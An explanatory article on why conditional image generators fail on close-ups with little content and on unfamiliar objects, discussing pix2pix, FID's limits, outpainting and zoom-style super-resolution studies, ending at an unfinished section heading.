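# Why conditional image generators fail on close-ups and unfamiliar scenes, and why a discriminator's score does not reveal it

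## Conditional image generators and two kinds of difficult input

A conditional image generator is a machine-learning model that produces an image from an input, such as a photograph, a sketch, a map of labelled regions or a sentence. The output should look real and fit the input. These models work best on inputs that resemble their training examples. They tend to fail when the input carries little information about the scene, as a close-up of a wall does, or when it shows things that the training examples lacked.

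Both weaknesses already appear in pix2pix, an early general-purpose system that Isola, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016). They used one method for many tasks, including turning label maps into street photographs, outlines into handbags and day into night. They also printed examples picked from among their worst results, with a caption that lists two common failures: artifacts where the input is sparse, and "difficulty in handling unusual inputs". The two failures have different causes, and the selected examples don't show how often either occurs.

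### What goes in and what comes out

The generator receives an input x and returns an image y. Many images would usually fit x, so an ideal generator draws from the conditional distribution p(y|x), which gives the probability of each image given the input. To let its output vary, the generator also receives a list of random numbers z, known as noise. The same x with a new z should give another image that fits.

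In outpainting, x is a photograph and the model generates what lies beyond its borders. Given the middle of a beach, it adds more sand and sea on either side. In super-resolution, x is a small, coarse image, such as a face 32 pixels wide, and y is a larger, sharper version with eyelashes that the model had to invent. In another task, x is a label map, which marks each region of a picture as road, car, tree and so on, and the model generates a photograph with those things in those places. In text-to-image generation, x is a sentence such as "a red bicycle against a wall". How much of the image x determines varies a lot across these tasks. A label map specifies where every car is but not its colour, while the sentence about the bicycle specifies almost nothing except the bicycle and the wall.

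Real generators can fall well short of the ideal. Isola and colleagues found in early experiments that their generator learned to ignore the noise z. They switched to dropout, which disables random parts of the network, and still saw only minor variation in the output. For a given input, pix2pix returns more or less one image, even when many would fit.

The same problem exists outside image generation, sometimes in a form easier to check. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), Krüger, Materne and colleagues trained models to propose six design parameters for a gas-turbine combustor from three performance figures. Many designs can meet the same three figures, so the researchers measured both how closely the designs hit the target and how varied they were.

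### How a GAN learns

pix2pix is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the idea in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where they compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The generator makes images. A second network, the discriminator, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. That number is the discriminator score. Training repeats three steps:

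1. Take a batch of real images and have the generator make a batch of fakes.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its score goes up on the real images and down on the fakes.
3. Make new fakes, run them through the discriminator, and adjust the generator in whatever direction raises their scores.

If this worked perfectly, the fakes would match the real images so well that the best possible discriminator would give every image a score of ½.

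In the conditional version that Isola and colleagues used, the discriminator receives the input along with the image, and it scores the pair. With $\hat{y} = G(x,z)$ for the generated image and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the objective is

$$V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D(x,y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(x,\hat{y})\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term averages over real pairs from the training data, and the second averages over real inputs paired with generated images. Training the discriminator D raises the total, and training the generator G lowers it. pix2pix adds an L1 term, the average absolute difference between the generated pixels and the true ones, with a weight of 100.

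Giving x to the discriminator makes a large difference. Isola and colleagues generated street photographs from label maps, ran a separate recognition network on the results, and counted how many pixels it assigned to the category given in the label map. Real photographs reached 80%, and a generator trained with only the conditional objective reached 57%. When the discriminator received the image without the label map, the figure fell to 22%, because the generator had collapsed into making nearly the same picture for every input. A discriminator that never receives the label map cannot penalise a convincing street that doesn't match it. Adding the L1 term, which compares each output with the correct one, closed most of the gap (64% without the label map and 66% with it).

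The two terms also have different effects where the input allows several plausible outputs. If a pixel could plausibly take several colours, the value that minimises L1 is their median, so uncertain regions come out visibly blurry and greyish. Blur also makes a fake easy to tell from a real photograph, so training against the discriminator pushes the generator away from it. The pix2pix discriminator, called a PatchGAN, scores patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averages the results. In the words of Isola and colleagues, it forces outputs that are "sharp, even if incorrect". The correct colours are still uncertain, but the output no longer has the blur that would show this to a user.

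### How a diffusion model learns

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes the training as a prediction task. Training mixes a real image $y_0$ with random noise ε to get $y_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where a larger t means more noise and less image. A network then learns to predict ε from $y_t$ and t by minimising the squared error. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, moving to a slightly less noisy image each time until a clean one remains. In a conditional diffusion model the network also receives x at every step, so the prompt or the known part of a photograph can steer the whole process. The predicted noise, divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, approximates the score function, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable.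 The score function is unrelated to the discriminator score, and basic diffusion training uses no discriminator.

### Little content and unfamiliar content

GANs and diffusion models both learn from a finite set of examples. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or extremely rare in it, so whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. A photograph of a yak is out-of-distribution for a model trained on city streets, but ordinary for one trained on Himalayan farms. *EMoE* (2025) estimates how far a text-to-image diffusion model is extrapolating beyond its training data. The estimate was low for an English prompt and much higher for its Finnish translation, presumably because Finnish was much rarer in the training text.

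Such inputs cause trouble because both terms of the GAN objective are averages over inputs from the training data. An input unlike any of these contributes to neither average, so training never directly constrains the generator's output for it. That output may still be fine, but it depends on parameters fitted to other inputs.

A low-content input can be familiar and still be difficult, because it fits many different scenes. Suppose someone asks for an outpainting of a photograph that shows only white plaster. The wall could belong to a Greek house, a hospital corridor or a garage. Even if white plaster is very common in the training data and the model has learned p(y|x) perfectly, it still has to guess, because p(y|x) is spread over all those scenes. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model, and a low-content input has a lot of it. The sparse regions in the pix2pix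 caption are a local version of this. An outline drawing may be detailed at the edges and blank in the middle, so the generator has little information about what belongs in the blank part.

A semantically novel input shows objects, or combinations of objects, that the training data lacked. Such an input can be detailed and fairly unambiguous. For example, anyone who knows that vets operate on horses could look at a sharp photograph of a horse on an operating table and say roughly what lies outside the frame: lamps, a hard floor, people in gowns. But a model whose training images show horses only in fields and stables has not learned what surrounds a horse in an operating room.

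Statisticians draw a closely related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, inherent in the process that produces the data, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from limited training data. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) also lists vague prompts and limited training data as separate sources of uncertainty in text-to-video generators. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces some image classification errors to ambiguous or noisy inputs and others to out-of-distribution ones. An unusual input makes an error more likely but not certain. In one of the paper's examples, an image of an odd-looking wooden spoon received a high uncertainty estimate even though the classifier had labelled it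 correctly.

The remedies differ as well. Adding enough photographs of equine surgery to the training data should fix the failure on the horse image. The plaster image needs more input, such as a wider shot or a line of text, because training on more photographs of plaster cannot show the generator what stood next to this particular wall. Failure is also harder to define for the plaster image. A hospital corridor is a good answer if the user wants any plausible room around the plaster, but it is probably wrong, even from a better model, if the user wants the actual room.

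A close-up can have both problems at once. Moving the camera towards the wall removes clues about the surroundings and changes the scale. A training set of photographs taken from across the street may contain many plaster walls, but perhaps none where the grain of the plaster fills the frame. Adding close-ups to the training data would then help with the unfamiliar scale but not with the ambiguity. It is hard to tell from one bad output which problem caused it.

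### FID rates sets of images

Researchers often report the quality of a generator as its Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and kept the values from one of its last layers as a description of each image. For each set they computed the mean and the covariance of these values. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

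$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. As a check, they damaged a set of face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and in another test replaced a growing share of the faces with pictures of other things. FID rose steadily with each kind of damage.

So FID gets worse when enough images are bad, but it can't be used to identify which ones. A single picture among 50,000 has a weight of 1/50,000 in the mean, so one ruined output hardly changes the result. The formula also leaves out the input x. If a generator's outputs were shuffled so that every label map was paired with an image of a different street, the FID would stay the same. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), on systems that transmit the meaning of an image and reconstruct the image at the other end, calls FID "dataset-level, not sample-level"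 because it doesn't measure whether a particular image kept the content of its source.

Even for whole sets of images, FID can get worse as the images improve. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied the number of denoising steps in one diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better individual images, as judged by ImageReward, an automatic quality score. FID improved along with quality on two datasets of faces, but got worse on three datasets of varied scenes (COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet). Outpainting and text-to-image generation mostly deal with varied scenes, so this result is a problem for using FID to evaluate them.

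### Generators and discriminators in 2026

GANs were once the dominant approach to image-to-image translation and super-resolution, but diffusion models have overtaken them on quality and diversity, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that three other families now lead the field. The first is diffusion models and their close relative, flow matching, which learns to carry noise to an image along a straighter path and so needs fewer steps. The second is autoregressive models, which turn an image into a sequence of discrete codes, or tokens, and predict them in order, much as a language model predicts words. The third is hybrids, which use an autoregressive model to plan the image and a diffusion or flow model to render it. GANs are still used where an image has to be generated in a single fast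 pass. Flow matching consistently beat a conditional GAN in the combustor tests of Krüger and colleagues, but those tests used a dataset of 1,295 designs, not images.

Discriminators are still common because developers use them to train parts of systems that are not GANs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) includes an autoregressive generator that predicts image tokens and a decoder that turns the tokens into pixels. NVIDIA trained the decoder with a PatchGAN discriminator, the design from pix2pix, alongside an L1 term and other losses. This discriminator is unconditional, meaning it receives only the finished image, so the other losses have to keep the output faithful to its source. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) also uses a discriminator to help train a decoder that takes a single denoising step at each of several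 image sizes.

The other main use of discriminators is to speed up diffusion models. Developers train a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher", and a discriminator helps keep the student's images sharp. In *NitroFusion2* (2026), the discriminator is a frozen, text-conditioned diffusion model with small trainable parts attached. In *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to cut a text-to-image model from eight steps to two. Their "real" examples were images from the eight-step teacher, which worked much better than outside images. With outside images, the student developed marked artifacts, which they attributed to the discriminator responding to texture and frequency differences between any diffusion output and a natural photograph. A high score from their discriminator therefore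 means that an image resembles the teacher's output, not necessarily that it looks real.

Users of these systems normally never encounter the discriminator because, as Chen points out, a GAN needs it only during training. Anyone who wants to check outputs by their discriminator score has to keep the discriminator after training and run it separately.

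## Close-ups and other inputs with little content

### When the input fits every scene

Suppose an outpainting model receives a small crop of rough grey texture and has to generate the rest of the photograph. The texture could belong to a concrete wall, an overcast sky or the flank of an elephant. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a perfect model would put on each complete picture y:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

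The prior p(y) is how probable the picture is before the model takes the crop into account. The likelihood p(x|y) is how probable this crop would be if that picture were the true one. (This differs from the "likelihood" that some generative models compute for a whole image, which tends to be high for flat images.) The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose the prior is 0.6 for a wall, 0.3 for a sky and 0.1 for an elephant, and the crop fits all three equally well, with a likelihood of 0.2 each. The products are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, which rescale to the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because any likelihood shared by all three cancels. A model that samples from these probabilities draws an elephant one time in ten, so when the subject is an elephant, even a perfect sampler is wrong nine times in ten. More training cannot fix this, and a discriminator that receives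 the crop along with the output has no basis for giving the wall a low score, because a wall fits the crop.

Over all such crops, the sampler picks the right kind of scene 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A generator that always draws a wall is right 60% of the time, so developers who compare the two on average accuracy will choose it, even though it always fails on elephants.

Now widen the view so that it takes in the edge of an ear and some dry grass. Suppose this larger input has a likelihood of 0.01 under the wall, 0.01 under the sky and 0.9 under the elephant. Then

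$$p(\text{elephant}\mid x)=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.01\times 0.6+0.01\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.1}=\frac{0.09}{0.099}\approx 0.91.$$

The likelihoods affect the result only through their ratio. The wide view is 90 times as probable under the elephant as under the other two, enough to outweigh prior odds of nine to one against the elephant. The prior also matters. A model trained mostly on street photographs might give elephants a prior of 0.001, and the same wide view would then raise the probability of an elephant only to about 0.08.

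### Blur, one guess or many samples

A real generator's output for an ambiguous input depends on how its developers trained it. For example, one pixel just outside the grey crop might have a brightness of 40 in the wall picture, 80 in the sky picture and 20 in the elephant picture, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that minimises the average squared error outputs the mean, 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 50, which is wrong in all three cases. Across the whole image, this averaging overlays the three pictures and produces a blur.

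An L1 loss leads to the median instead, which is 40 here because the wall alone has more than half of the probability. In an example from Isola and colleagues, a bus comes out grey with L1 alone and red when they add a discriminator that judges one pixel at a time. The label map marks the bus but not its colour, so the red is a guess.

People find the sharp guesses much more convincing. When Isola and colleagues generated aerial photographs from maps and showed them to people next to real ones, the L1 version fooled participants on 0.8% of trials and the version with a discriminator on 18.9%. They also generated label maps from street photographs, a task where each pixel has a correct answer. L1 alone got 86% of the pixels right, and the discriminator alone got 74%. At a glance the discriminator-trained maps looked like the real ones, but they contained many small objects that weren't in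 the photograph.

A GAN often draws the same thing on every run, as pix2pix does when it ignores its noise input, though in principle it could use the noise to draw a wall on one run and an elephant on the next. A diffusion model starts each run from fresh noise and produces one sharp picture. If it has learned p(y|x) well, ten runs on the grey crop should give about six walls, three skies and one elephant, but a user who generates a single image sees only one of these possibilities.

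There is some evidence for this difference in inpainting, which means filling a hole inside an image. In *Image Inpainting via Iteratively Decoupled Probabilistic Modeling*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared models at filling large holes in photographs of places. They measured fidelity by precision and diversity by recall. A diffusion model and a GAN called MAT had nearly the same precision (0.962 and 0.965), but the diffusion model had higher recall (0.975 against 0.939). These figures describe whole sets of images, so they don't show how much the outputs for a single hole vary.

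As a compromise, Li and colleagues proposed a model that fills the hole in several passes, each time keeping only the pixels with the lowest estimated uncertainty as context for the next pass. Going from one pass to three, in both training and testing, lowered FID from 2.95 to 2.36. The model still sometimes failed "when only a few hints are given". It filled a hole covering part of a notebook with background, and it left a bus incomplete. Li and colleagues put this down partly to weak semantic understanding. A strong prior would also favor filling the hole with background, since background often appears next to more background. Repeated samples differed mostly in fine detail, not in large structures, so even a model that can give several answers may cover only a narrow range of them.

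### Narrow and wide views

Models that extend a photograph into a full panorama can be tested on inputs that show more or less of the scene. Karimi Dastjerdi, Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues (2022) built a GAN for this task, ImmerseGAN, in *Guided Co-Modulated GAN for 360° Field of View Extrapolation*. They tested it on 1,170 panoramas, half indoor and half outdoor, and cut crops 40, 60, 90 and 120 degrees wide from each, for a total of 4,680 test images. Each model generated the whole panorama from a single crop. The results below are FIDs, so lower is better. pix2pixHD is a high-resolution successor to pix2pix, and CoModGAN is the inpainting model from which they developed ImmerseGAN.

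| Model | 40° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pixHD | 226.4 | 163.2 | 100.2 | 58.1 |
| CoModGAN (adapted to panorama shape) | 79.1 | 67.7 | 46.3 | 35.3 |
| ImmerseGAN | 37.9 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 28.9 |

All three models did worse on narrower views, but a narrower view both gives the model fewer clues and leaves more of the panorama to generate. A 40-degree crop covers a ninth of the horizon, and a 120-degree crop covers a third. Karimi Dastjerdi and colleagues say the task gets easier with wider views "since fewer pixels need to be out-painted". Another problem with the pix2pixHD figures is that the model's panoramas all showed the same pattern on the left side, a sign of mode collapse, in which a GAN produces nearly the same output for every input.

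Ambiguity alone should not raise FID. A perfect sampler that draws each completion from p(y|x) would complete some crops of elephants as walls and some crops of walls as elephants, but over the whole test set its mix of panoramas would match the real one. Its FID would be close to zero at both 40 and 120 degrees. The rising figures therefore show that real generators produce less realistic panoramas when they have more to invent, but not how often they pick the wrong scene.

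Training on matching crops seems to have helped a great deal. CoModGAN hides random parts of the picture during training, so it rarely trains on a single rectangular view with everything around it missing. ImmerseGAN trains on crops between 40 and 120 degrees wide, the same range as in the test. It also shifts each panorama sideways before passing it to the discriminator, so that any visible seam between the left and right edges counts against the generator, and it uses a network adapted to the two-to-one shape of a panorama.

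The change of shape did little on its own. At 40 degrees it lowered CoModGAN's FID from 82.8 to 79.1. The rest of the drop, to 37.9, came from the new crops and the sideways shift together, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The improvement was much larger at 40 degrees than at 120, which fits the idea that practice on narrow crops was the main cause. If so, much of the penalty for a narrow view came from unfamiliarity with narrow views, and training can fix that. (A second version, which lets the user choose a scene label, scored about the same at 40 degrees and slightly worse at 120.)

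*Genesis* (2026), a more recent generator of satellite images, shows the same pattern. Its FID is about 3.2 when 25% of the image is missing, 8 at 50% and 17 at 75%. The paper attributes this to the loss of context, but the size of the hole alone could explain it. The first term of FID is a squared distance, so if the generated area shifts an image's features in proportion to its size, tripling that area would raise the term ninefold. FID actually rose about fivefold. Li and colleagues also found higher FIDs for large holes than for small ones with every model they tested, including Stable Diffusion (2.11 against 1.32).

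A cleaner test, which none of these three studies ran, would keep the hole the same size, change only what is visible, and compare each output with the true scene. For example, it could use crops of bare plaster and crops of the same size that include a door handle.

### Enlarging beyond the training scale

Super-resolution runs out of information in its input faster than outpainting does. *Chain-of-Zoom* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2025) enlarged the centre of ordinary photographs up to 256 times. Its inputs and outputs were both 512 pixels wide, so at 256 times, an output of more than 260,000 pixels had to come from a two-by-two-pixel patch of the original.

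Kim and colleagues worked with a diffusion model trained to enlarge images four times. Such a model learns from pairs of sharp images and degraded copies, and they argue that what it learns is closely tied to the scale and kind of degradation in those pairs. Stretching a patch of four pixels across the full input produces a smooth smear with no edges for the model to sharpen. This input has almost no content, and it is also out-of-distribution because training included nothing like it. Applying the model to it once produces blur and artifacts, or no meaningful fine detail at all.

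The method deals with the second problem by enlarging in steps. The model enlarges the image by a factor of four, the program cuts out the centre and stretches it back to 512 pixels, and the model enlarges that. Four rounds enlarge the image by a factor of 256. Each step stays within what the model was trained to do, because its input is the fairly sharp output of the previous step rather than a blur. The model doesn't need retraining.

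Repeating the steps does not bring in any missing content. With each round the crop shows less of its surroundings, and a patch of elephant skin looks more and more like any other grey surface. To compensate, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, writes a short description before each step. It receives the current crop and the wider image from one step earlier, together with a note that the second image is a zoom-in of the first. The description then guides the enlargement. With $x_i$ for the image after step i and $c_i$ for the description, each step after the first follows

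$$p(x_i\mid x_{i-1},x_{i-2})=\int p(x_i\mid x_{i-1},c_i)\,p(c_i\mid x_{i-1},x_{i-2})\,dc_i.$$

The integral averages over the descriptions that the language model might write. The enlarging model receives information from the wider image $x_{i-2}$ only through these descriptions. In the elephant example, the word "elephant" can substitute for the wide view after the ear has left the frame. But because the description is based on images that the system already has, it contains no new observation of this particular elephant. It carries earlier clues forward and adds the language model's general knowledge of what things look like up close.

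Kim and colleagues tested the method on 800 photographs from DIV2K, a standard dataset. The table gives scores from MUSIQ, a network that rates image quality without comparing the image with an original, and higher scores are better.

| Enlargement | Model applied once | Steps without text | Steps with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| 16× | 51.3 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| 64× | 22.5 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
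| 256× | 28.9 | 46.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from working in steps. At 256 times magnification, the steps alone add 17.4 points and the descriptions add another 1.5. At 16 times, the version without descriptions scores slightly higher than the one with them. The pattern at 256 times is similar on NIQE, a second measure where lower is better. A single application scores 16.2, the steps alone score 10.0, and the steps with descriptions score 9.8. The gain also appears with another super-resolution model, S3Diff, where the full method raised MUSIQ at 256 times from 25.9 to 43.6.

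These scores don't show whether the detail is correct. Nobody has a real photograph of the same spot at 256 times magnification, so the researchers could only use measures that rate an image on its own. A crisp picture of concrete would score well even if the photograph showed an elephant. The measures also give odd results on images this degraded. At 64 times, enlarging each pixel into a plain square scored 37.7 on MUSIQ, while applying the model once scored only 22.5.

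*OracleZoom* (2026) uses a more direct check in its comparison with Chain-of-Zoom, one that can catch a sharp image of the wrong thing. A judge receives the real image window that a zoom step should magnify and two candidate results, and can flag either candidate for hallucination, meaning content that the real window does not support. The hallucination rate is the share of the 480 judgments at each scale with a flag.

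### When the added clue is wrong

A wrong description can do more harm than no description. For example, the language model might describe the grey crop as "concrete wall". If the generator treats those words as 90 times as probable for a wall as for a sky or an elephant, the probability of a wall rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and that of an elephant falls from 0.1 to about 0.002. The next step then starts from a picture of concrete, and the language model, given that picture, is even more likely to write "concrete".

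Kim and colleagues found that when the language model received only the current crop, it sometimes wrote incorrect descriptions, which produced unwanted hallucinations. It did better at low enlargements when it also received the wider image. For one photograph, it correctly listed a dog, a stick and water at low enlargements, but it described the same scene incorrectly at higher ones, where both images are close-ups and the wider one is partly invented.

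To improve the descriptions, they trained the language model further with reinforcement learning. A larger vision-language model scored each description from 0 to 100, and the training also penalised repetition and phrases such as "first image", which the enlarging model cannot use. Before this training, the language model described one crop by repeating "orange fur texture", and afterwards it wrote "fur". Its description of another crop changed from "ant leg" to "crab claw". The 25 people surveyed preferred the results after training. The survey asked whether a zoom sequence looked like what one would see on zooming in, so it measured plausibility. The researchers list as a limitation that errors build up over repeated steps.

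A system can limit the damage by using a description only when the language model is confident in it. *Preserving Subject-Clarity in Image Outpainting with Multiscale Wavelet Supervision* (2026) deals with subjects cut off at the edge of the frame. A vision-language model names the subject, gives the direction in which it continues and describes a plausible continuation. If the frame cuts through lettering, the model also proposes the missing letters and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The system uses the proposed letters only when the rating is high, but it can still use wrong letters if the model is confident in them.

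An image can also contain misleading clues. In *Image2Reverb*, Singh, Mentch and colleagues (2021) trained a conditional GAN to predict how a place echoes from a single photograph of it. The output is a sound, but the model still has to infer a whole space from a limited view. Their supplement includes four challenging images: a doorway painted on a wall, a mural of a street with a tree, a reflective puddle photographed from a low angle, and a street with strong shadows. Unlike a close-up with little content, all four have plenty, but it led the system to misjudge depth. For the street with shadows, it predicted an echo more like a room's than an outdoor one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood favours the wrong answer, so the prior may be closer to the truth than the result. A wider view would probably help with the mural, because it would show the edges of the wall.

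In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave their system something closer to a blank input. They replaced its estimated depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is, with a map that had the same value everywhere. With a value of 0, the average time for the echo to die away was 2.0 seconds, close to the normal 2.1. With a value of 0.5, it rose to 3.6 seconds. Neither map contains any information about the actual room, but the model treated the first as a small space and the second as a large one. An image generator could similarly treat a featureless crop as evidence for a particular kind of scene.

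### Close-up references of the real object

A user can photograph a surface up close instead of describing what it probably looks like. *MicroZoom* (Huynh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary smartphone photograph of an object with a few close-ups taken through a consumer microscope. The system then generates a very large image in which the whole object has microscopic texture, at enlargements of 65 to 350 times.

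Critics of Chain-of-Zoom object that each step takes as input the details the previous step invented. With no real reference to correct them, the errors compound and the result drifts away from the actual object. A chain of fourfold enlargements needs four or five steps to reach the magnifications in their tests.

Huynh and colleagues fine-tune a large image model separately for each object. They shrink the microscope images to make blurry copies and train the model to recover the sharp versions. A general model's prior covers every surface in its training data, and this fine-tuning narrows it mostly to the surfaces of one object. The equivalent for the grey crop would be training on close-ups of that same elephant, so that walls and skies would hardly come up.

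The system still works in two steps, for instance 20× and then 5×, because a single step tends to produce patches that look right individually but don't join into a regular weave or grain. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the first step pass into the second, and they accept this to get a more regular overall pattern. Where an object has several materials, a map of the regions specifies which texture belongs where.

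They tested the system on 21 household objects, including leaves, fruit, fabrics and plastics. For the automatic comparison, they shrank microscope images, had each system enlarge them, and compared the results with the originals using DISTS. This metric measures how different two images look while tolerating small shifts in texture, so a lower score is better. In the survey, 79 people saw a real microscope image next to the outputs of all five systems and chose the output most consistent with it.

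| System | Close-up references | DISTS | Votes for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroZoom | yes, with fine-tuning | 0.213 | 52.6% |
| UltraZoom | yes, with fine-tuning | 0.232 | 36.4% |
| Chain-of-Zoom | no | 0.297 | 6.2% |
| ContinuousSR | no | 0.296 | 2.9% |
| IPAdapter with ControlNet | yes, without fine-tuning | 0.324 | 2.0% |

The system in the last row also received close-up references, but only as an extra input to a general model, and it came last on both measures. So a reference is not enough if the model has not learned how to use it at this scale. A separate comparison supports this. Fine-tuning on the close-ups improved DISTS from 0.330 to 0.232, and all of MicroZoom's other additions improved it only to 0.213. UltraZoom, an earlier system that enlarges in a single step, scored slightly better than MicroZoom on a measure of how well the fine texture matches in frequency.

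Chain-of-Zoom's result is weaker evidence against chains. Chain-of-Zoom had no access to the microscope images, so the comparison mixes the effect of the chain with the effect of the missing references. A fairer test would give the same references to a long chain and a short one.

References don't remove the ambiguity completely. The microscope images show what the fibres of a cardigan look like, but not where each fibre lies in the parts that nobody photographed. Huynh and colleagues say they aim for plausible detail, not exact reconstruction. Their system also shifts colours, as it did with a strawberry and a blue cardigan, because the training images come from a microscope and the input from a phone. Textures sometimes spread from one material into the next, even when the map of regions marks the boundary. The method is also slow, since every new object needs its own fine-tuning. Enlarging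 one image from 300 to 40,000 pixels wide took about 20 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Current image editors

General-purpose image editors can now sharpen and enlarge photographs on request, with no special training for the task. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) tested one of them, from Google, on damaged and low-quality photographs covering 13 kinds of subject and seven kinds of damage. The categories included fabric texture, small faces and digital zoom, which all require the output to show detail that the input lacks. Close-ups of plain surfaces were not a category.

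The editor's worst errors were inventing objects or people and changing the main structure of the scene. These were especially common with small faces, dense crowds and heavily damaged inputs. A milder error was too much detail, such as overly dense hair or exaggerated texture. Sun and colleagues compared 12 prompts on 35 images. Prompts that only asked for a better picture averaged two severe errors each, or about 6% of the images. Prompts that also asked the editor to preserve the original content averaged 0.5, or about 1.4%. This added instruction can only make the editor fill gaps less freely, because it adds no information about what was in the photograph.

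The errors hardly affected scores that rate an image by itself. Of the 12 prompts, one without a fidelity instruction scored highest on three such measures, including MUSIQ, but worst on all three measures that compare the output with the true image. People had a similar bias. Twenty participants rated the results of five systems on 20 images and gave the editor the highest average. They favoured sharp, richly detailed pictures and rarely marked one down for altered backgrounds, shifted colours or invented texture.

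Sun and colleagues also ran four of the prompts three times on each image to check whether the output was stable. They tested whether any run scored differently from the others, found a significant difference in only 2 of 24 tests, and concluded that the editor was mostly consistent. But the three runs are interchangeable, so none should score consistently higher than the others, however much the pictures vary. Their visual examples are better evidence. On some complex or badly damaged images, repeated runs changed the main object's colour or structure, as one would expect from a model that samples when the input allows several answers.

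## Objects and scenes missing from the training data

A featureless crop is hard because too many outputs fit it, but a detailed image can also be hard if it shows objects missing from the training data. For example, a generator trained on street scenes without yaks has not learned to draw one, even when its input is a sharp photograph of a yak in a city street. It usually substitutes something it did learn to draw and rarely produces noise or an error, so the output can be a good image but show the wrong object.

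Developers sometimes create these gaps on purpose. Huang, Iizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Multi-domain Semantic Artwork Synthesis*, built a generator that turns label maps into landscape paintings. They collected 50,000 landscape photographs and discarded 15,000 whose label maps contained irrelevant labels, such as people or animals. They also merged similar labels, such as moss and grass, and ended up with 16. These choices make sense for landscapes, but they leave the generator with no label for a cow and no way to distinguish a mossy bank from a grassy one.

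### How substitution works

Many conditional generators have two parts. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a decoder turns the features into an image. Both parts learn from the same examples, so the features describe whatever helped with those examples. With street photographs, that might be the size and darkness of a shape, the roughness of its surface and whether it has wheels. When the photograph of the yak arrives, three things happen:

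1. The encoder describes the yak with the features it has: large, dark, rough, no wheels. It has no feature for yaks.
2. The decoder draws what usually went with those features in training, which might be a hedge. It also adds what usually stood near hedges, such as a garden gate.
3. The output is a sharp, realistic street with a hedge in it.

This is substitution: replacing an unfamiliar object with something common in the training data.

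A method by Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Mean Matching for Content Addressability of GANs*, carries out a similar process as an explicit search. They took a GAN that makes images from noise z and a separate recognition network E, which extracts features. Given example images, they searched for noise that would produce images with similar features. For one example x, one output and the simplest way of comparing features, the search is

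$$\min_z \bigl\| E(x) - E(G(z)) \bigr\|^2.$$

The example x can be any image, but the output must be G(z) for some z, so it is always an image the generator can make. Jitkrittum and colleagues also limited the size of the entries of z, because extreme values give unnatural images. If x lies outside the generator's range, the search therefore returns a natural-looking image from inside the range whose features are close to those of x.

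Suppose E measures bulk, roughness and wheels on a scale from 0 to 1. The yak scores (0.9, 0.7, 0.1), a hedge (0.6, 0.9, 0) and a van (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). The squared distance from the yak is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 for the hedge and 0 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the van, so the search returns the hedge. A better recognition network, with a feature for horns, would move the yak further from both. But the search would still return a hedge or a van, because the generator couldn't draw a yak.

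A conditional generator normally produces its output in one pass or a series of denoising steps, without this search. Bayes' rule gives a more general account and explains why a model can be confident in a substitution. Suppose a model's prior is 0.7 for a van, 0.3 for a hedge and zero for a yak. The input fits neither the van nor the hedge well, with likelihoods of 0.00001 and 0.0004 respectively. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.000007 and 0.00012, which rescale to about 0.06 and 0.94. The tiny likelihoods were a sign that neither answer explains the photograph, but rescaling removes it. Ten samples from this model would show nine or ten hedges, whereas ten samples for the grey crop would show a mixture of walls, skies and perhaps an elephant. Agreement between samples therefore does not prove that the model has recognised the object.

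A generator may replace an object missing from its training data with something else, such as a yak with a hedge. Failures are often less clear-cut than this. The generator may also leave the object out, distort it, or keep it but surround it with a scene that doesn't fit.

### People, cars and fences

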